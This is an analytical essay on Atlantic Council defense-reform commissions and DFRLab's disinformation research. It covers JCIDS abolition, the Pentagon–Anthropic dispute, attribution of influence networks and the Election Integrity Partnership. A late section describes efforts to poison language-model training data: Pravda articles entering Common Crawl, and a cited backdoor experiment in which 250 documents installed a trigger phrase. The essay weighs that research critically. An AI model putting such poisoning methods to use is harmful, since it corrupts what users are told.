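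The innovation commission can claim some credit for the pilot, but its claim to the wider reform is weaker because portfolios were already in use. Another Navy office had organized itself into eight of them in 2021, a year before the commission began, and the commission used that office as a case study.

For about two decades, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) required the military services to seek joint approval for what a new system had to do. The innovation commission proposed a faster version, with a separate route for mature commercial products. The software commission later asked the Pentagon to exempt software requirements from JCIDS if they fell below the threshold for major programs.

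Congress had already exempted programs on a special software pathway in the 2020 authorization act and ordered a broader modernization of the requirements system in the 2024 act. Hegseth and his deputy went much further in an August 20, 2025, memo that gave officials 120 days to abolish JCIDS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* directed the joint council to stop approving the services' own requirements as far as the law allowed. A replacement took effect on January 15, 2026, according to *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of slides posted by MHSRS, a military health research symposium.

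Others have a better claim to credit for the Pentagon's decision to end its JCIDS process. An article on the Hudson Institute website credits Bill Greenwalt and Dan Patt, who had told the new administration in February 2025 to "Burn it down." Think tanks have an interest in exaggerating their influence, but that advice was closer to what Hegseth did than either commission's proposal. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) reported that people had recognized the need for reform for years. The commissions may have added to the pressure, but many others were also pushing for reform.

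The Pentagon's investment budget had more than 1,700 line items, nearly 700 of them under $20 million. A manager who found a promising technology midyear often needed approval from Congress to pay for it with money from another line. The innovation commission wanted to eliminate at least 200 lines a year for three years.

A commission that Congress set up to study defense budgeting also recommended merging budget lines, and the deputy defense secretary ordered the Pentagon to adopt the changes it could make immediately. The newsletter article *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* links the consolidation in the 2025 reforms to that commission. The software commission also noted that its funding proposal echoed one from the congressional commission. In this case, the Council's panels seem to have supported an existing idea rather than originated it.

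### Moving between the Council and government

Ideas can spread through people who change jobs, even when no memo cites them. Eric Lofgren helped write the innovation report until February 2023, when he left for government service. He became the lead staff member for acquisition on the Senate Armed Services Committee. That committee's version of the 2024 authorization bill included a section on modernizing requirements, which the commission listed among the actions consistent with its work. The innovation report discloses Lofgren's move on its title page but doesn't mention it where it lists the Senate provision.

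Peter Modigliani, who co-wrote both reports, was advising the under secretary for acquisition by March 2025 through the company Govini. The under secretary's office published the portfolio strategy later that year. Modigliani therefore had access to the relevant officials, but this doesn't show what he contributed or whether they had already decided what to do.

Ideas also flow from the Pentagon to the Atlantic Council. Emerson Brooking took leave from DFRLab to work at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2023, then returned. Whitney McNamara, the lead author of both reports, had earlier worked on innovation policy in the defense secretary's office. Much of what the commissions recommended may have been what frustrated officials already wanted, written down by their former colleagues.

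### Testing, human control and sponsors

A critic could object that the Pentagon has good reasons to buy slowly, because testing takes time and a mistake in a weapon can kill people. Faster purchases would also benefit the companies that paid for the software commission.

McNamara and colleagues answer that the existing tests are poor as well as slow. The military built its test ranges decades ago, before it had to test digital systems. They propose better simulation, shared test data and continued monitoring after a system enters service. This is reasonable, since a test before delivery can't show how software will perform after months of changes. Small releases can also be easier to check than one large release every few years.

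The paper goes further for companies with strong testing facilities, recommending that the Pentagon explore standards under which they could certify their own products. The stated aim is to stop the department from being a bottleneck. Several sponsors could benefit directly, so the paper should have explained more fully who would check the companies' results.

The performance targets carry risks too. The software commission suggested releasing updates more than once a week, with fewer than 10 percent of them causing disruptions. A program that released one update a week with a 10 percent failure rate would have about five disruptions a year. That may be tolerable for office software but not for missile defense, though the commission says the failure target depends heavily on how the military uses the software.

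Human control is a bigger gap. None of the software commission's nine recommendations addresses when a person must approve the use of force, even though one of its hypothetical examples has an Army division using AI to recognize targets and automate parts of command. Better testing can show whether a system identifies tanks accurately, but it can't settle whether the system should be allowed to fire at them on its own.

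The advice to buy commercial software by default most clearly fits the sponsors' interests. The commission suggests that the military's own software teams could cut staff positions and buy more licenses, which would increase sales for software companies. But US law already requires the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, and not every recommendation favors every sponsor. The recommended open interfaces would make it easier to replace a large contractor such as Lockheed Martin, one of the commission's five main sponsors.

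### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Human control of military AI became a public dispute in February 2026. Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to open its AI to unrestricted military use or risk losing its contract, Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin reported in *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (2026). Anthropic rejected contract language allowing "all lawful purposes" and insisted on barring the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On March 4 the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk. In *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen (2026) called this an unprecedented step against an American company.

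Owen Daniels, a Forward Defense fellow who also worked at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's bargaining power was limited because its competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms. He thought the company risked losing influence over how the military adopted AI. The Council publicized his comments in *Daniels in PBS News on Anthropic’s bargaining power with the Pentagon* (2026). He later said in a CNN article that Anthropic could lose customers' trust, and on a NewsNation panel that the Pentagon feared other AI companies would follow Anthropic's example, according to the Council's *Daniels quoted in CNN article on the Anthropic safety saga* (2026) and *Daniels featured on NewsNation panel on the Pentagon’s use of AI* (2026).

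Daniels was right that Anthropic couldn't make the Pentagon accept its terms. In his reported comments, though, he discussed leverage, not whether the company's two limits were good policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, came closer to addressing that question in the same Associated Press article. He said that the law was not keeping up with the technology, but that this did not give the Pentagon "a blank check".

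Courts have split over the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different rule. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic petitioned the court again on October 13. Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

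Explaining the appeals court's reasoning, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform certain national security tasks. The software commission wanted vendors to keep updating and improving their products after a sale, but this also lets a commercial AI vendor restrict what its product does. The commission's partial answer was open interfaces and contracts that let the Pentagon switch suppliers. Switching helps if another company offers acceptable terms, but it does not settle who should decide what military AI may do.

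## Disinformation research and the dispute over it

The dispute over the Atlantic Council's disinformation research was also about who should decide, in this case about what people may post online. Before the Council created DFRLab in 2016, the lab's team had attracted notice in Washington by using geotagged selfies to show that Russian soldiers were in Ukraine, according to *US forensic team helps Facebook battle fake social media*, a Reuters story reprinted in Deccan Chronicle. In the summer of 2018, the lab still had only four staff in Washington.

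DFRLab does open-source investigation, which is research using only publicly available material, such as posts, images and public records. Outsiders can therefore check much of its work. But its researchers can't see the login records, phone numbers or payments that a platform such as Facebook holds, and that information would often identify the person behind a fake account.

### From suspicious posts to a suspect

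An investigation often starts with posts that look copied. Researchers list the accounts behind them and look for signs of common management, such as similar names, close creation dates, or identical text. They then work outward through the pages those accounts follow, like and repost. This can show that a network exists, but naming its operator requires evidence that ties the accounts to a person or an organization. For the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, DFRLab cites website forensics that led to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea.

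A case from the Philippines shows how hard that last step can be. In April 2026 the army killed two university students in a clash with communist rebels. The army said everyone killed was a fighter, while student groups said the two were civilians. During the protests that followed, the replies to posts by student and labor groups filled with formulaic comments and AI-generated images accusing the groups of being fronts for the insurgency.

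In *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook pages* (2026), DFRLab identified twenty-seven pages that this campaign had targeted. The public "likes" of some commenting accounts led DFRLab to six anti-communist pages with names such as "Cvsu Kilos Na Busted". All six were created between February 26 and April 24. They shared content, and roughly the same accounts boosted them. DFRLab was confident they belonged together. It then looked for links to the army's 2nd Civil-Military Operations Battalion and found five, none of them conclusive.

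| Link to the battalion | Why it is weak alone |
|---|---|
| The page of the battalion's 3rd Company followed two of the network's pages, each with under 200 followers | A counterinsurgency unit may follow pages it agrees with |
| Network accounts engaged with pages using the 2nd Company's name, one of which reposted a network page a day after it became active | DFRLab couldn't tell whether the reposting page was official |
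| Network accounts followed a page that took part in a one-day burst of identical anti-China posts in October 2025 | Copied posts suggest coordination but don't identify the army |
| The 1st Company's page was one of only thirty-five followers of an account in that burst | Following an account is different from running it |
| Some accounts listed the armed forces or the battalion as an employer, or showed a uniform with the branch's patch | Users can invent an employer, and every battalion in the branch has the same patch |

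DFRLab concluded with moderate confidence that the battalion, or people connected to it, may have been supporting the network. It could not rule out that sympathizers or a hired PR firm did the work, and it did not accuse the armed forces as an institution.

DFRLab's conclusion is careful, but its five links are less independent than it suggests. Most are follows or interactions between accounts, and DFRLab found some of them by starting from the network's own follow lists. That kind of search will probably turn up military pages near anti-communist ones even if soldiers don't run the network. It would have helped to check how many other tiny anti-communist pages the battalion's companies follow, because if they follow dozens, following these two is weak evidence.

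A second network used the same comment sections to attack President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and promote his rival, Vice President Sara Duterte. DFRLab assigned its fifty profiles to Spamouflage, a pro-China operation that Meta has attributed to Chinese law enforcement. AI-generated images helped DFRLab make this link. Hashtags tied the profiles to a larger Facebook network, which had posted the same images as X accounts that another think tank, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, had already identified. The attribution to China therefore depends on earlier work by others.

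AI seems to have improved the look of Spamouflage's propaganda more than its reach. In *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026), DFRLab found 90 Facebook and 13 Instagram profiles attacking the Tibetan exile government before its April vote. Their images were better than those in a 2022 campaign, which DFRLab attributed to AI, but almost no real users responded. Fake profiles shared one post more than 300 times, but it got no organic engagement.

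### When the inference fails

Posts that repeat Kremlin messages can look the same whether the account's owner works for the Kremlin or believes the messages. DFRLab faced this problem in March 2018, after the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in England. In *#PutinAtWar* (2018), it examined @Ian56789, one of the ten most-retweeted accounts posting about the poisoning. The account used a photograph of a male model, gave inconsistent details about its owner's life, and often talked to known pro-Kremlin accounts. Its owner's blog had suggested that the CIA killed the Russian opposition leader Boris Nemtsov, on a day when managers at a St. Petersburg "troll factory" had ordered staff to post about the murder.

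DFRLab left open whether the account was part of an organized operation, but thought the Nemtsov post suggested it was. Four weeks later the man behind the account identified himself and gave Sky News an interview. DFRLab then added a note that the account appeared to be pro-Kremlin "rather than one directly run by a Kremlin operation".

The Nemtsov clue was weak because many people unconnected to the troll factory were also writing about the murder that day. British newspapers went much further than DFRLab and called the man a Russian bot. Some people suspected that the Council was the newspapers' source, but Channel 4 confirmed that the main story came from the UK government's own research, while allowing that DFRLab's work might have contributed to it.

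### Chatbots and AI-made news

Most of DFRLab's main AI studies from 2025 and 2026 showed that false content appeared somewhere, and a few also counted views, but none measured whether anybody changed their mind.

Of DFRLab's studies, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) comes closest to showing what a chatbot told users. DFRLab collected posts from June 12 to 15, 2025, by Grok, the chatbot built into X, and used an OpenAI model to identify nearly 130,000 about the war. The most detailed test concerned an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had over 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a community note (a correction written by users) appeared under the video, 31 percent of the replies accepted that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. After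 the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times when calling the video fake, though some replies still treated the footage as real.

The 31 percent error rate applies only to Grok's answers about one video. When asked about a false story that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, Grok consistently replied, in more than 170 answers, that it could not verify the claim. Later evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond Grok and beyond this war. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions and found a factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections.

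It is much less clear how many people rely on such answers. When MPR News (2025) covered the Grok study, AI and social media companies had released no data on how often people ask chatbots about current events. A Reuters Institute survey across dozens of countries found that about 7 percent of people get news from AI.

DFRLab also studies whether propagandists can plant material in the sources that chatbots use. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a study with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports 1,907 links on Wikipedia to the network's sites, in forty-four languages. It also reports 153 community notes on X that cited the sites, mostly to debunk them. The two teams then asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini about content from the network, and none warned users away from it. The teams called this a simple test and gave no failure rate.

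Academic researchers ran a more systematic test a month later for a peer-reviewed paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They gave four chatbots thirteen prompts based on Kremlin claims, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland to get 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations came in response to very specific prompts on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers blamed "data voids", topics with little trustworthy information online, and found little evidence that Russia had successfully "groomed" the models.

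Thirteen prompts are too few to show which explanation is right, and the two overlap. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not its owners were targeting chatbots. But the 5 percent figure is a reason to be less alarmed, especially as the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use as training data. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny fraction of its billions of pages. To find out whether such archiving affects models, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a known article and checked whether it completed the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a false story from the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs"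 in Ukraine.

The same test failed for another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda articles because most are newer than the model's training data. DFRLab's prediction that the articles "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" therefore goes beyond its evidence. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a large model, but those documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier than changing its answers about Ukraine.

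Ordinary technical problems can keep propaganda out of Common Crawl's archive. Glassbridge, a group of sites run by Chinese PR firms, builds its pages with JavaScript that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages.

Audience numbers feature most in DFRLab's work on YouTube. In *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), Iryna Adam and Eto Buziashvili described twenty-six channels that mixed real news with invented events, such as the destruction of the port of Mykolaiv. Video descriptions on at least one channel still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits. The channels had more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion of them on a single channel. Part of that total may come from older videos, because the oldest account dates from 2007 and DFRLab thinks some accounts were repurposed in 2025.

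Similar channels also appear around elections. *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) covers forty-two channels that posed as Canadian news outlets. Many such operations are probably run for advertising money, although DFRLab couldn't confirm that the twenty-six channels earned any. DFRLab's *Examining the Future of AI* page also lists a Bulgarian Facebook network that sent readers to a website that made money from fabricated articles.

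To measure persuasion, researchers would have to show such material to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' beliefs. DFRLab's methods are instead suited to finding the material.

### Training and policy work

DFRLab teaches open-source investigation methods to journalists, activists and researchers through its Digital Sherlocks program. Its 360/Open Summit, a conference that began in 2018, brings such investigators together with officials and technology companies.

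In 2023 the Democracy + Tech Initiative's Task Force for a Trustworthy Future Web published *Scaling Trust on the Web*, a report on "trust and safety", the industry's name for protecting users from abuse. The task force wanted governments and foundations to fund work that companies neglect, including shared open-source tools, independent research, and protection for people harassed for doing trust and safety work. It also recommended learning from older fields such as cybersecurity, and expected generative AI to worsen existing harms. The plan relied heavily on outside funders, which became a problem when the US government withdrew from the field in 2025.

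### The Facebook partnership

In May 2018 Facebook was under heavy criticism for failing to stop Russian propaganda before the 2016 US election. *Announcing New Election Partnership With the Atlantic Council* (Harbath, 2018) said that DFRLab would give the company "real-time insights" into disinformation and monitor particular countries during elections. Facebook never published the size of its gift, but Brookie told Reuters it was enough to put the company at the top of the Council's donor list, alongside the British government.

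That summer Facebook removed thirty-two pages and accounts that posed as American leftists and minority activists. It had shown some of them to DFRLab a day before announcing the discovery. Facebook declined to say who was responsible, and DFRLab pointed out that the pages resembled Russian ones from 2016. Reuters noted that the arrangement suited Facebook, because accusing a government is awkward for a company that wants to do business in that country.

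The media watchdog FAIR criticized the partnership within days, in an article that ZNetwork republished. FAIR pointed to the Council's government and arms-industry funders and asked how such an organization would define "misinformation". It also said that DFRLab had done no work on covert American propaganda. *Facebook's blatant propaganda partnerships* (2018), a later FAIR article republished by Salon, also criticized Facebook's partnerships with two US-funded democracy institutes. The Atlantic Council had said in its announcement that DFRLab would monitor elections independently and publish what it could prove or disprove.

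FAIR was right that news stories about the partnership should have mentioned the funders. Its suspicion that DFRLab goes easy on Western-aligned governments looks weaker now, because the lab linked networks to the security forces of the Philippines, a US treaty ally, in both 2020 and 2026. In the 2026 investigation, the lab also blamed Meta, a Council donor, for weak enforcement. These findings don't address the complaint about American propaganda.

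Facebook's control over the evidence is a bigger concern than the gift. When a company chooses which accounts to show a researcher in advance, the researcher can analyze each one carefully and still give the public a skewed picture of what is on the platform. Comparing everything Facebook shared with DFRLab with everything it removed in the same months would show how skewed that picture is.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

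DFRLab's most disputed project was the Election Integrity Partnership, which began in July 2020. Its other members were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public and the research company Graphika. The partners tracked false claims about fraud and about how and when to vote. Election officials and civic groups could send in reports, and the partners' analysts, many of them students, found more cases themselves. An analyst opened a "ticket" for each case and could add staff from Facebook, Twitter or another platform, who then decided what to do.

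DFRLab put the number of cases at roughly four hundred in an early memo. In its final report in 2021, the partnership counted 639 tickets and said the platforms had acted on 35 percent of the links it reported to them, mostly by adding labels.

Investigators for the House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, subpoenaed the tickets and published a staff report in November 2023 alleging that the government had used the partnership as a middleman to censor Americans, conservatives in particular. They had good evidence in some of the tickets, in which analysts had recommended that platforms remove posts. Another good piece of evidence was an email of July 31, 2020, in which Brookie told colleagues that the partners had set up the project "at the request of DHS/CISA", the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency.

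The universities gave a different account. They said that Stanford students who had interned at CISA noticed that local election officials had nowhere to report false rumors, and that the observatory proposed the project to fill the gap. The partners said that CISA had not founded, funded or controlled the project, and that they themselves had no power to remove anything.

Brookie wrote his email at the time and had no obvious reason to invent a request, so it deserves more weight as evidence of the project's origins than the partners gave it in their later statements. The email doesn't show that CISA chose which posts to report or that platforms felt bound to obey. CISA was part of the Trump administration in 2020, which makes a plot against conservatives less likely, though officials can act without the White House's approval.

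A related case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sued federal officials, accusing them of pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. On June 26, 2024, the Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they hadn't shown that pressure from officials had probably caused the restrictions on their own posts and would probably cause more. She noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started doing so before much of their contact with officials.

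The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, and it did not clear the partnership, which was not a defendant. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought one of the users had proved enough to sue and that White House officials had probably coerced Facebook.

Investigators could answer the question the Court left open if they had better records. The tickets show what the partnership asked for, but investigators would also need the platforms' internal messages about the same posts, the rule each moderator applied and the time of each decision. It would be strong evidence of pressure if staff agreed that a post broke no rule but removed it because an official was angry, or if officials threatened regulation shortly before a platform changed its policy. Investigators could also compare similar posts reported by officials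 and by ordinary users. If the platform removed both at the same rate, government involvement probably made little difference.

In an August 2024 letter to Jordan, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressured the company in 2021 over posts about COVID-19, but that Meta itself decided to remove them. The letter doesn't show what happened to the partnership's reports a year earlier.

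### After the federal cuts

Stanford scaled back its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation, and the National Science Foundation canceled grants for research on misinformation. The Council's donor list doesn't break gifts down by program, so it is unclear how much funding DFRLab lost.

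DFRLab has kept publishing, often with partners and mostly about places outside the United States. Between July and November 2026, it released a series on Armenia's June election with local journalists and other investigators. They traced how a fabricated story about a Russian ban on Armenian tomatoes spread to eighteen languages in twenty-nine hours. Another study in the series found that Armenian media had resisted Russian content fairly well.

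DFRLab's Mark Scott has published two papers in 2026, one with Richard Woods, on how the European Union's 2028–2034 budget should support democratic resilience and independent oversight of technology. The papers' case may be sound, but DFRLab is the sort of organization that could apply for such money.

Researchers have lost access to data that new funding would not replace. Meta recently hid information about who shares a post, which DFRLab says has made it harder to trace where malicious content spreads.
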